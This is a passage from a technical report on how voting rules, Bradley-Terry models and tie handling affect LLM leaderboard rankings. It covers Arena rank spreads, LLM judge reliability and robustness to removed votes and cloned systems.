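With one attempt per question, the best methods reached an agreement of only 0.78 to 0.86. At 0.79, about 20 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order. Pooling the four competitions raised the best agreement to 0.865, which 21 methods reached. Many voting rules must agree here because, with one attempt per question, the majority relation orders models by accuracy. For a small benchmark like this, more attempts will improve the ranking more than a more sophisticated rule would.

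A few rules still did badly with all the data. Minimax's agreement was as low as 0.68 on one competition. It was also among the least stable rules on the pooled questions, where its rankings from one attempt agreed with its own rankings from 80 attempts as little as 0.77 on average. This weakness is predictable because minimax judges each system by a single defeat.

Stable rankings can also be misleading. One version of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes systems with low Borda scores, was the most stable method on the pooled questions at 0.89, but its one-attempt rankings agreed less well with accuracy, at 0.81. Adding each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, led to a similar trade-off. It reduced the variation in one-attempt rankings by 16% to 52% and improved agreement with accuracy on three competitions, but it reduced agreement on the hardest,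 where greedy answers were a poorer guide to the models' usual answers.

No amount of data will bring all the methods together, because they don't all estimate the same thing. The study gives an example with eight questions:

| Number of questions | Models that solve them |
|---|---|
| 2 | B and C |
| 3 | A only |
| 3 | A and B |

Of eight questions, A solves six, B five and C two, so A has the highest accuracy. Counting only the questions that one model in a pair solves and the other doesn't, A beats B 3–2 and C 6–2, while B beats C 3–0. A Bradley-Terry fit to these counts puts B narrowly first because of its 3–0 record against C. Repeating the eight questions a thousand times would not change either ranking.

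The study uses accuracy as its reference, so high agreement shows that a method ranks models much as average accuracy does, not that either ranking is right. Eighty attempts also give a precise ranking only for those 30 questions, and another year's competition might favour different models.

### Resampling questions and changing measurements

An evaluator can estimate how a new set of questions would change a ranking by resampling the existing ones. When Gordienko and colleagues did this with MMLU, the samples preserved the Condorcet winner 87.1% of the time and the full ranking 75.6% of the time. They used the same questions for every model within a sample because a hard set of questions usually lowers every model's score. If each model had a separate sample, differences in question difficulty would look like differences between models.

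These percentages are not the probability that the observed winner is truly best. Resampling draws from the observed results, so a lead that arose by luck carries over into the resamples.

The same study tested how much the running times could change before the ranking did. Each model's time could vary independently within a fixed range, while accuracy and response length did not change. The figures show how often the result stayed the same under every combination of changes.

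| Change in running time | Same Condorcet winner | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| up to 5% | 92.4% | 80.9% |
| up to 10% | 85.5% | 67.3% |

A busy server could easily change a response time by 10%, so when speed is one of only three voters, the evaluator should measure it several times or count very small differences as ties. Adding more accuracy questions would not reduce the noise in the speed measurement.

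### Dropping a few votes

Another test measures how few votes an evaluator would have to remove to change the result. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores. They removed the most influential votes first and then refitted the model to confirm the change. They also tried reversing votes instead of removing them.

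| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Reversed to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

The researchers chose the five votes, out of 57,477, for their effect on the ranking. When they changed 30 Arena votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. The fact that five votes were enough mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. If two equally good systems meet 400 times, the margin between them typically varies by about 20 votes through chance alone, so a lead that five votes can reverse is not reliable.

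Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested how many changes it took for the lower-ranked system to overtake its rival with a confidence interval entirely above the rival's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as a swap in rank alone. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, removing two votes swapped the models, and removing 19 separated their intervals in the opposite order. That boundary probably involves a model with few votes, since removing 19 could hardly do this to models with about 1,800 votes each, the dataset's average.

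They conclude that MT-Bench is generally more robust than leaderboards based on public votes. MT-Bench may simply have had a clearer winner, because it compares six models and the Arena dataset has 64. An evaluator can use the test to find ranks that depend on a handful of votes, but it doesn't replace a confidence interval. It shows how a worst-case choice of votes could change the ranking, which is more relevant to deliberate manipulation than to chance.

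### Giving reliable judges more weight

If some judges are less consistent than others, the evaluator can filter their verdicts or give them less weight. Huang and colleagues propose rewording each prompt several times, asking an LLM judge to compare all the systems' answers under each wording, and keeping only the wordings that produce few cycles. This should remove some unreliable verdicts, but it may also remove prompts on which the systems are nearly equal or really do form a cycle. The remaining prompts may then no longer represent what users ask.

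Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, weight the judges instead. They add a sensitivity γₖ for each judge *k* to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = σ(γₖ(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*))

If *i* is stronger than *j* by 0.5, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers *i* 73% of the time, while a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 prefers *i* only 56% of the time. For closely matched systems, the information in a vote grows with the square of the judge's sensitivity, so one vote from the first judge gives about as much information as 16 from the second. The method estimates the sensitivities and the systems' strengths together, without human labels. Doubling every sensitivity and halving every strength would leave the predictions unchanged, so the method fixes the product of the sensitivities at 1.

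In simulations with judges of this kind, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model's intervals contained them less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. Xu and colleagues warn that more data can therefore make a ranking "more confidently wrong".

Pooling good and bad judges is a serious problem for the intervals but not necessarily for the order. If every judge sees every pair equally often, a stronger system still has a higher expected win rate in the pooled votes, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit still approaches the right order. The order can be wrong if weak judges handle particular pairs, such as those involving new systems. Under balanced judging, the main gains from weighting judges are better intervals and fewer wasted votes.

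Xu and colleagues point out that sensitivity measures how strongly a judge responds to the ranking the model has learned. A highly sensitive judge can therefore be wrong if that ranking is wrong. Suppose four out of five LLM judges consistently prefer longer answers and the fifth checks the facts. The learned ranking will mostly follow length, so the fact-checker will get a low sensitivity estimate and less weight. The weighted ranking may then be worse than one that counts all five judges equally.

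The same thing can happen to people with minority tastes. If most annotators like cautious answers and a few consistently prefer blunt ones, the model treats the few as poor judges of quality. The evaluator can avoid this by first testing whether each person gives the same answer when shown the same comparison twice, and giving full weight to the votes of those who do.

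## Recording, modelling and breaking ties

Most of the calculations so far assumed that every comparison has a winner, but judges often have no preference. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 129 models, and 20.4% of the comparisons were ties. An evaluator has to decide how these judged ties affect the scores. The evaluator must separately decide how to handle final ties, where the rule or the statistical uncertainty leaves two systems tied in the ranking.

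### Counting judged ties

Suppose A wins 30 comparisons against B, loses 20 and ties 50. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A's win rate is 55%, which is its average score per comparison. If the evaluator drops the ties, the win rate is 60%, which is how often A wins when the judge has a preference.

The two figures can be much further apart. If A wins five comparisons, loses none and ties 95, its win rate is 52.5% with half-wins and 100% without the ties. A buyer would want to know that A was never worse and that the choice rarely mattered, so it is best to publish wins, losses and ties separately. Where a site lets visitors reject both answers, the evaluator should also keep those votes apart from ordinary ties. Neither kind changes the margin, but a buyer has reason to worry if both answers were bad rather than equally good.

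For a single pair, dropping ties and counting them as half-votes give almost equally strong evidence that A is better. Lee reports that counting ties as half-votes raises the number of votes needed for one of the closer pairs from 186 to 300. But Lee's formula uses the variance of a coin flip for every vote, and half-votes lower the variance because they fall midway between a win and a loss. In the example above, the formula gives 263 decisive votes, or 526 comparisons if half of them are ties. With half-votes it gives 1,052 comparisons, but the ties halve the variance, and correcting for that brings the number back to 526.

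Evaluators also create ties when they ignore small differences in a measurement. Suppose three systems take 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16 seconds, and differences of up to 0.10 seconds count as ties. The fastest system ties with the middle one, and the middle one ties with the slowest, but the fastest beats the slowest. Rounding the times to the nearest tenth of a second would make ties transitive, but it would separate 1.04 from 1.06 seconds while tying 1.06 with 1.14.

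### Two models that predict ties

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, so an evaluator who uses it must drop or split them. Two older extensions include ties in the model. Here πᵢ denotes e^(*uᵢ*), where *uᵢ* is the strength of system *i*.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds some threshold:

P(*i* wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ)

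P(tie) = (ν² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / ((πᵢ + νπⱼ)(νπᵢ + πⱼ))

The logarithm of ν is the threshold. When ν = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

In R. R. Davidson's model of 1970, the weight of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(*i* wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of strengths. With 30 wins and 20 losses, A is therefore 1.5 times as strong as B, and ν is 50/√(30 × 20), or about 2.04. Fitting the Rao-Kupper model to the same results gives a ratio of 1.31 and a ν of about 3.06. On the chess rating scale, the size of A's lead depends heavily on the method:

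| Treatment of the 50 ties | Strength of A relative to B | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | 1.22 | 35 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.31 | 47 |
| Dropped | 1.50 | 70 |
| Davidson | 1.50 | 70 |

Two leaderboards that treat ties differently can therefore publish very different gaps from the same votes, although all four methods put A ahead.

With more than two systems, Davidson's model no longer gives the same scores as dropping ties. If *wᵢⱼ* is the number of times *i* beat *j*, *tᵢⱼ* the number of ties and *nᵢⱼ* the number of comparisons, the fitted strengths satisfy

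Σⱼ (*wᵢⱼ* + *tᵢⱼ*/2) = Σⱼ *nᵢⱼ* (P(*i* beats *j*) + P(tie)/2)

for each system *i*. The left side is the system's wins plus half its ties. When every pair has met equally often, the argument that gives Bradley-Terry the same order as Borda works here too, because the expression in brackets on the right depends only on the difference in strengths and rises with it. Davidson's model then ranks systems by wins plus half-ties, exactly as the simple half-win method does. The two methods differ only in the gaps between scores and in whether they can predict ties.

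### Tie rates that vary between pairs

A single ν implies that all evenly matched pairs tie equally often. That is unlikely, since two systems trained on the same data may give nearly identical answers, and so tie more often than two equally good systems from different developers that write in different styles. Giving each pair its own ν would allow for this, but the Arena data had 3,455 pairs, some with few votes from which to estimate it.

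Ameli and colleagues' factored tie model is a compromise. It sets the logarithm of ν for each pair to

ηᵢⱼ = *gᵢ* · *φⱼ* + *gⱼ* · *φᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* is a list of *k* tie parameters estimated for system *i*, and *φᵢ* is a list of *k* constants fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each system's parameters affect the tie rates of all its pairs, and a larger *k* allows more complicated patterns of ties.

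The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, weighted towards pairs that met often. The held-out columns cover only the tenth of the data not used in the fit, so errors can be compared within a column but not between training and held-out data.

| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper, training | Rao-Kupper, held out | Davidson, training | Davidson, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
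| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 per system | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 per system | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 per system | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

With 20 tie parameters per system, the training error is lowest, but the held-out error is about as bad as with a single tie parameter. That version has 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs, so it largely memorises the training data. Using ten per system roughly halves the held-out error.

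Better predictions of ties barely changed the rankings. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 models, including versions that dropped ties or split them. Kendall's τ between any two of the rankings was at least 0.96, so at most about 2% of pairs were in a different order, mostly among lower-ranked systems. An evaluator who only needs a ranking has little reason to fit a factored tie model. Such a model is more useful for predicting how often users will notice a difference between two systems.

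### When ties decide a cycle

Under a Condorcet rule, the treatment of ties can determine the winner. Suppose three systems meet 100 times per pair:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30 | 20 | 50 | +10 |
| B against C | 40 | 35 | 25 | +5 |
| C against A | 45 | 38 | 17 | +7 |

The majority relation is a cycle. Ranked pairs keeps the strongest victories and drops the one that would complete the cycle, so the evaluator has to choose how to measure the strength of a victory.

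If strength means margin, the rule keeps A over B and C over A and drops B over C, so the ranking is C, A, B. If strength means winning votes, the number of wins on the winning side, then C over A has strength 45, B over C has 40 and A over B has 30. The rule then drops A over B, and the ranking is B, C, A. Minimax and Schulze's rule give the same ranking as this rule under each definition. Borda's rule, counting each tie as half a win, puts A first with 101.5 points to C's 101 and B's 97.5, so each system comes first under some reasonable method.

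If there are no ties and every pair has met equally often, the two definitions agree, because a larger margin then always means more wins. Kemeny's rule does not require choosing between them, because a tie supports neither order of a pair and so only the margin affects which ranking agrees best with the voters. Here that ranking is C, A, B.

Margins take into account the prompts won by each side, whereas winning votes count only those won by the victor. The case for winning votes is that ignoring C's victory over A disregards 45 prompts that C won, while ignoring A's victory over B disregards only 30 that A won. But A won 38 prompts against C, and B won only 20 against A, so ignoring C's victory goes against a net 7 prompts rather than 10. Winning votes can also make weak evidence look strong, since a 45–44 result with 11 ties counts for more than a 30–0 result with 70 ties.

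Winning votes are also sensitive to the design of the voting form. If the form had no tie option and judges split their votes evenly on comparisons they would have called ties, the three results would be 55–45, 52.5–47.5 and 53.5–46.5, and both definitions would rank the systems C, A, B. Removing the tie option would therefore change the winner under winning votes even if the judges' preferences stayed the same. Margins seem the better default for evaluation data.

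The evaluator must also define a majority. If a system had to win more than half of all 100 comparisons to beat a rival, no system here would beat any other and there would be no cycle to resolve. Whichever definition is used, these results are weak evidence for any ranking, because two equally good systems with 50 decisive comparisons would produce a margin of 10 or more about one time in five.

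### Shared ranks and half points

Borda's rule usually gives tied systems the average of the points for the places they share. If the ranking for a prompt has A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, the points are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. This is the same as giving each system one point for every system it beats and half a point for every system it ties with.

Averaging matters most when graders mark answers only right or wrong. Suppose *k* of *m* systems solve a question. Each of them beats *m* − *k* systems and ties with *k* − 1, while each system that fails ties with *m* − *k* − 1. The difference in points is

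(*m* − *k*) + (*k* − 1)/2 − (*m* − *k* − 1)/2 = *m*/2

which doesn't depend on *k*. Every question is therefore worth the same, and Borda's rule ranks the systems by accuracy.

If ties earn nothing, hard questions count for more. Suppose ten systems answer three questions. Only A solves the first, and eight systems, including B but not A, solve the other two. If a system earns one point for each win and nothing for a tie, A gets nine points and B gets four, although B solved twice as many questions. If each tie earns half a point, B leads by 15 to 10. Giving extra weight to hard questions may be a good idea, but an evaluator should do it deliberately, not as a side effect of how a program handles ties.

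Copeland's rule uses judged ties only to work out who won each pair. If a pair is drawn, each system gets half a point, and these half points can decide the ranking. Suppose that among five systems, X beats two rivals and loses to two, while Y beats X and draws with the other three. Y leads by 2.5 to 2 with half points, but X would lead by 2 to 1 if draws earned nothing. Half points seem fairer here, because Y never lost and X lost twice. But a single judgment can still change a system's score by half a point, since a 31–30 win earns a full point and a 30–30 draw earns half.

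### Does a tie mean that two systems are equal?

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the systems are close in strength. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a tie is mainly evidence about the question. For example, almost any two models will tie when asked for the capital of France.

They tested this on three sets of Arena votes, covering about 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 searches and 30,000 conversations about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley-Terry, predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated them. A draw normally moves the two ratings closer together. When they skipped the updates after draws, prediction accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still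 had to predict draws. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on draws, which were slightly rarer (0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate) only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

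Lee found a much stronger link between ties and close results. Across 34 Arena pairs, the correlation between a pair's tie rate and the size of its margin was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs closer than 60–40.

Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the question has a large influence. Lee averaged hundreds of votes per pair, which evens out differences between questions and makes any effect of the pair easier to see. But averaging can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Lee's near-even pairs tied almost twice as often as the typical pair, and a difference that large should also appear in single votes.

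The two studies may differ partly because they covered different ranges of strength. In Davidson's model, if equal systems tie 35% of the time, a lead of 100 rating points lowers the tie rate only to 34%, and a lead of 200 lowers it to about 32%. A standard tie model therefore predicts Tang and colleagues' nearly flat curve if most of their models were within 200 points of each other. Lee's pairs were often far apart, with a median split of 82–18. The two studies may also have counted different votes as ties, since their tie rates differ by a factor of about three. Lee's correlation comes from only 34 pairs, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from roughly −0.29 to −0.76.

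A single tie is thus weak evidence that two systems are equal, while a high tie rate over many varied prompts is better evidence. The gains that Tang and colleagues found don't show that leaderboards should drop ties, because they were small and came from rating systems that processed votes one at a time, whereas Arena fits all its votes together. An evaluator can fit the ranking with and without ties and check which version better predicts new decisive votes. If the two versions rank some systems differently, the evaluator can also check whether those systems received unusually easy prompts.

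### Ties from LLM judges

How often an LLM judge declares a tie depends heavily on how the evaluator asks for a verdict. The evaluator can have the judge score each answer separately, then compare the scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. The dataset's own reference scores tied on only 16% of pairs.

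Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, and it could detect a difference in most of the pairs it had tied when scoring answers separately. The judge had given both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs, but it called a tie in only 3.9% when it saw them together. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. When the judge compared these answers directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time, with accuracy rising from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones.

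A judge that compares answers directly and almost never calls a tie will sometimes choose between equally good answers, and any bias towards longer answers or the first position can then decide the result. Many evaluators ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the two conflict. Such a tie shows that the judge was inconsistent, which may be because the answers are equally good or because position affects this judge strongly.

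Instructions meant to remove bias can also produce ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested judges on answers that differed in how they displayed citations. When the content was equivalent, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference, and the judges correctly called ties.

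The researchers then gave the judges 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but only one had citations, and that one skipped or weakened a step in its supporting evidence. Two people independently agreed that the answer without citations was better in 91 of the pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0%. Under the strictest instructions, which the researchers intended as a stress test, these two judges chose the better answer only 11% to 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 2% of the time.

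Ties were appropriate in a third set of pairs, where one answer was only slightly more specific and people mostly called ties too. Whether a high tie rate is good or bad therefore depends on whether people can see a difference, and the evaluator can find out only by having people judge a sample of the tied pairs. Testing the judge on pairs with one clearly wrong answer is not enough, because the commercial judges in this study kept at least 93% accuracy on those.

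Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the judging into two calls. In the first, the judge removed the citation formatting but recorded each answer's reasoning and evidence. In the second, it compared the two records. The judges then chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, but the method cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call also noted any missing support, so it may have done part of the judging.

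### Breaking final ties

When a rule gives two systems the same score, the simplest solution is to give both the same rank. But some uses need a strict order, for example when a company will buy only one system or a final round has only eight places.

**Alphabetical order** is easy to reproduce, but it violates neutrality, because swapping two tied systems' names would change which one wins. It also gives developers a reason to choose names early in the alphabet. An evaluator may use it by accident, since many sorting programs leave tied entries in the order of the input file, which may be alphabetical.

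**A random draw** gives tied systems equal chances beforehand, but the published ranking still puts one above another for reasons unrelated to performance. A second draw might reverse their order, so the evaluator should fix and publish the method before seeing the results, and should not redraw.

**A second rule** can break a tie by using more of the data. In Example 2, Borda's rule ties A and B, but A wins their direct comparison 6–3. This approach is neutral between systems, but it can't break a tie between systems in symmetrical positions, as when the three rankings in Example 2 occur equally often. To break such a tie without a random draw, the evaluator has to favour a system, favour a prompt or bring in new information such as price. Letting the first prompt decide, for example, treats the systems equally but gives that prompt extra weight.

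Tie-breaks can also affect a ranking before the final step. In ranked pairs, if two victories have equal margins, the order in which the evaluator considers them can determine which one the rule drops. Considering them in alphabetical order would build the same favouritism into the rule.

### Arena's rank spread

A strict order can also conceal uncertainty. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh and eighth on Arena's overall leaderboard, although both scored 1503. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the models from seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. A two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of decisive comparisons.

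Arena gives every model a unique "raw rank" based on its score and shows uncertainty with a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

The table applies this definition to the top ten from 7 September 2026, using the scores and intervals that IT之家 reported. The rank spreads are calculated as if these were the only ten models. Labels such as "high" refer to settings of the same model.

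| Raw rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1502–1512 | 27,189 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 | 1501–1509 | 72,099 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 | 1493–1515 | 2,906 | 1–10 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 | 1498–1506 | 60,103 | 1–7 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | 1499 | 1489–1509 | 3,240 | 1–10 |
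| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | 1495–1501 | 76,015 | 2–10 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 | 1490–1498 | 61,238 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 | 1485–1503 | 5,125 | 1–10 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 | 1488–1498 | 35,174 | 3–10 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 | 1487–1497 | 24,064 | 4–10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second at best, because only Claude Fable 5's interval lies entirely above its own. It ranks tenth at worst, because all nine other intervals extend above 1495, the lower end of its interval.

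Gemini 3.8 Flash has a lower score than Claude Opus 4.6, but its best possible rank is first because it had far fewer votes, which widened its interval. A developer could truthfully advertise a new model as "statistically tied for first" mainly because few people have voted on it. Readers should look at the worst rank as well as the best.

Overlapping intervals don't divide a leaderboard into tied groups. Claude Fable 5.1's interval overlaps those of both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but those two intervals don't overlap each other. Any division into tiers therefore has to separate some models whose intervals overlap or group some whose intervals don't.

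Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser test. Claude Fable 5's interval lies entirely above those of four models in the table, but its rank spread overlaps all of theirs. All ten models are tied with one another by Arena's definition.

A difference between two scores can be statistically significant even if their intervals touch or overlap. The intervals for the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 meet at 1501, and the scores are 7 points apart. If the errors in the scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, which is less than the gap. Requiring the intervals to be separate would demand a gap of more than 4 + 3 = 7 points, which is too strict. Calculating an interval for the difference directly is better, and also allows for any correlation between the errors.

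To show that two systems are practically equal, the evaluator must first decide which differences are negligible. Lee makes the related point that a study with too few votes to find a difference has not shown that there is none. Suppose a difference of up to 10 points is negligible, which means the stronger model wins at most 51.4% of decisive comparisons. If we again treat the errors as independent, Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 (high) by 2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 8, so the two models are practically equal by this standard. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points, but with an interval from about −9 to 15, so we need more votes to tell whether those two are practically equal.

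## Testing a ranking against added, duplicated and specially trained systems

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with new votes on the same systems. But the list of systems also changes, and developers decide which systems are on it. An evaluator can test how much this affects the ranking by adding or removing a system, adding near-copies of one, and counting how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

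### Adding or removing a system

The simplest way to test how added systems affect a ranking is to remove each system in turn, recompute the ranking of the others and record which pairs change order. Twenty systems need only 20 recalculations. No pair changes order when systems are ranked by average scores on fixed scales, or by the majority relation when it forms a ranking, but pairs can change order under Borda's rule and the Bradley-Terry model.

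Zhang and Hardt introduced a harsher version of this test. They ranked the top fifth of the systems by mean win rate, then searched the other four fifths for the group whose addition would change that order most. They measured the share of pairs that changed order and the longest move any system made, as a fraction of the longest possible move. On more than half of the eleven leaderboards they tested, at least one system moved at least half the length of the list. On one leaderboard for image generators, 40% of the pairs among the top five systems changed order, or about four of the ten.

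They compared sensitivity with diversity, which measures how much the tasks disagree. For *m* systems and *n* tasks, add up each system's places over all tasks, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Diversity is then

1 − 12*S*/(*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

Diversity is 0 when every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. In Example 1 the totals are 9, 8 and 13, so *S* is 14 and diversity is 0.72. In Example 2 the totals are 17, 17 and 20, so diversity is 0.96.

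More diverse leaderboards were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.61 when sensitivity was measured as the share of pairs that changed order. Part of this is guaranteed, because an added system cannot change the order under mean win rate if all the tasks rank the systems the same way. The rest is weaker evidence than eleven leaderboards would suggest, because ten of them come from HELM and a related suite for image generators, and because Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing scores to compute diversity.

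Adding a system can't reorder the others on a benchmark that ranks by average score, so for seven such benchmarks Zhang and Hardt replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between systems on that task but shouldn't change their order there. Sensitivity to these changes had a correlation of 0.96 with diversity. The changes could reverse 54% of pairs of systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where diversity was 0.82, compared with 11% on GLUE, where it was 0.16. However, shrinking the differences on one task has the same effect as giving it less weight, and many evaluators would not call that an irrelevant change. The result mainly shows that the choice of weights matters most when tasks disagree. Social Foundations' *Bench Bench* project maintains both measures, so evaluators can use it to compare existing benchmarks.

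A worst-case search can find changes that would never happen in practice, but adding a single ordinary system can also change a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models with complete results on MMLU's high school world history questions. They ranked these models by their average place on accuracy, response time and response length, and then added Llama-2.

| Place | Before | After adding Llama-2 |
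|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-0613 |
| 2 | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-1106 |
| 3 | Claude-3-Opus | Qwen1.5 |
| 4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-3-Opus |

Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, so it didn't change any other model's place on accuracy. But it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus lost a place on time and GPT-3.5 didn't. One new model can change the gap between two others by at most one place on each metric, so Claude-3-Opus must have led GPT-3.5 by less than one place on average. The first list alone couldn't show that third place depended on Llama-2's absence. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

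Removing a system from a vote-based leaderboard also removes the votes on its comparisons, which adds noise to the ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this in a study of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Including or excluding one family of models moved other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these moves but not all. An evaluator should run the same check before attributing a change in rank to the ranking rule.

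### Clones under Borda and Condorcet rules

Near-copies are worth testing separately because developers can produce them easily. Nicolaus Tideman defined clones in 1987 as a group of candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between two of them. Clone independence requires that removing one member of the group change neither which outsiders win nor whether some member of the group wins.

Clones can hurt or help each other, depending on the rule. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary and ran as an independent. He received 95,519 votes and the Republican nominee received 86,923, so the Democrat won with 116,677. Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

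Under Borda's rule, copies of a weak system help whichever rival beats it most often. Suppose seven prompts give the order A, B, C and three give B, C, A, and every copy of C sits next to the original:

| Number of Cs | A's Borda score | B's Borda score | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 21 | 23 | 70% | 77% |
| 3 | 28 | 33 | 70% | 83% |
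| 10 | 77 | 103 | 70% | 94% |

Each added copy of C gives B ten more wins and A only seven, so one copy is enough to put B first in the Borda ranking, although A still beats B on seven of the ten prompts. A Bradley-Terry fit has the same problem when every pair is compared equally often, because it then gives the same order as Borda.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule resist clones. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that Tideman's original version of ranked pairs still failed in a small fraction of cases, and that he and Zavist fixed it in 1989. In Example 2, B beats each copy of C by 5, A beats B by 3, and each copy of C beats A by 1. These margins stay the same however many copies of C there are, so ranked pairs always keeps the victories by 5 and 3, drops those by 1, and ranks A first.

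Three other Condorcet rules can fail on the same example:

- **Copeland's rule** ties A, B and C. One copy of C gives B and the original C a second win each, so A is no longer among the winners.
- **Kemeny's rule** ranks A, B, C with 17 agreements, against 15 for B, C, A. Apart from comparisons among the Cs, each copy adds 11 to the first total and 12 to the second, so B comes first once there are four Cs.
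- **Minimax** ignores exact copies here but can fail if the versions form a cycle. If A has three versions that each lose to another by 6 to 3, their worst defeats are as large as B's, and B draws level.

Clone independence does not determine which clone should win. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, is clone-independent. Yet in a 12-voter example from Berker and colleagues, it elects one of two clones even though nine voters prefer the other. A stronger axiom, composition consistency, requires a rule to choose the best group of clones first and then apply the same rule within that group. A variant of ranked pairs satisfies this axiom when choosing winners, but no rule that treats all voters alike can satisfy the researchers' version for full rankings. A buyer choosing between two versions of one model should therefore look at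 their head-to-head results.

The definition is also strict. If an outsider ranks between two versions of a model on even one prompt, the versions aren't clones and the guarantee doesn't apply. An evaluator can still run the test by duplicating each system's results in turn and checking whether any other systems change order. But this test doesn't measure the advantage that near-copies gain from luck.

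### When each copy is another chance

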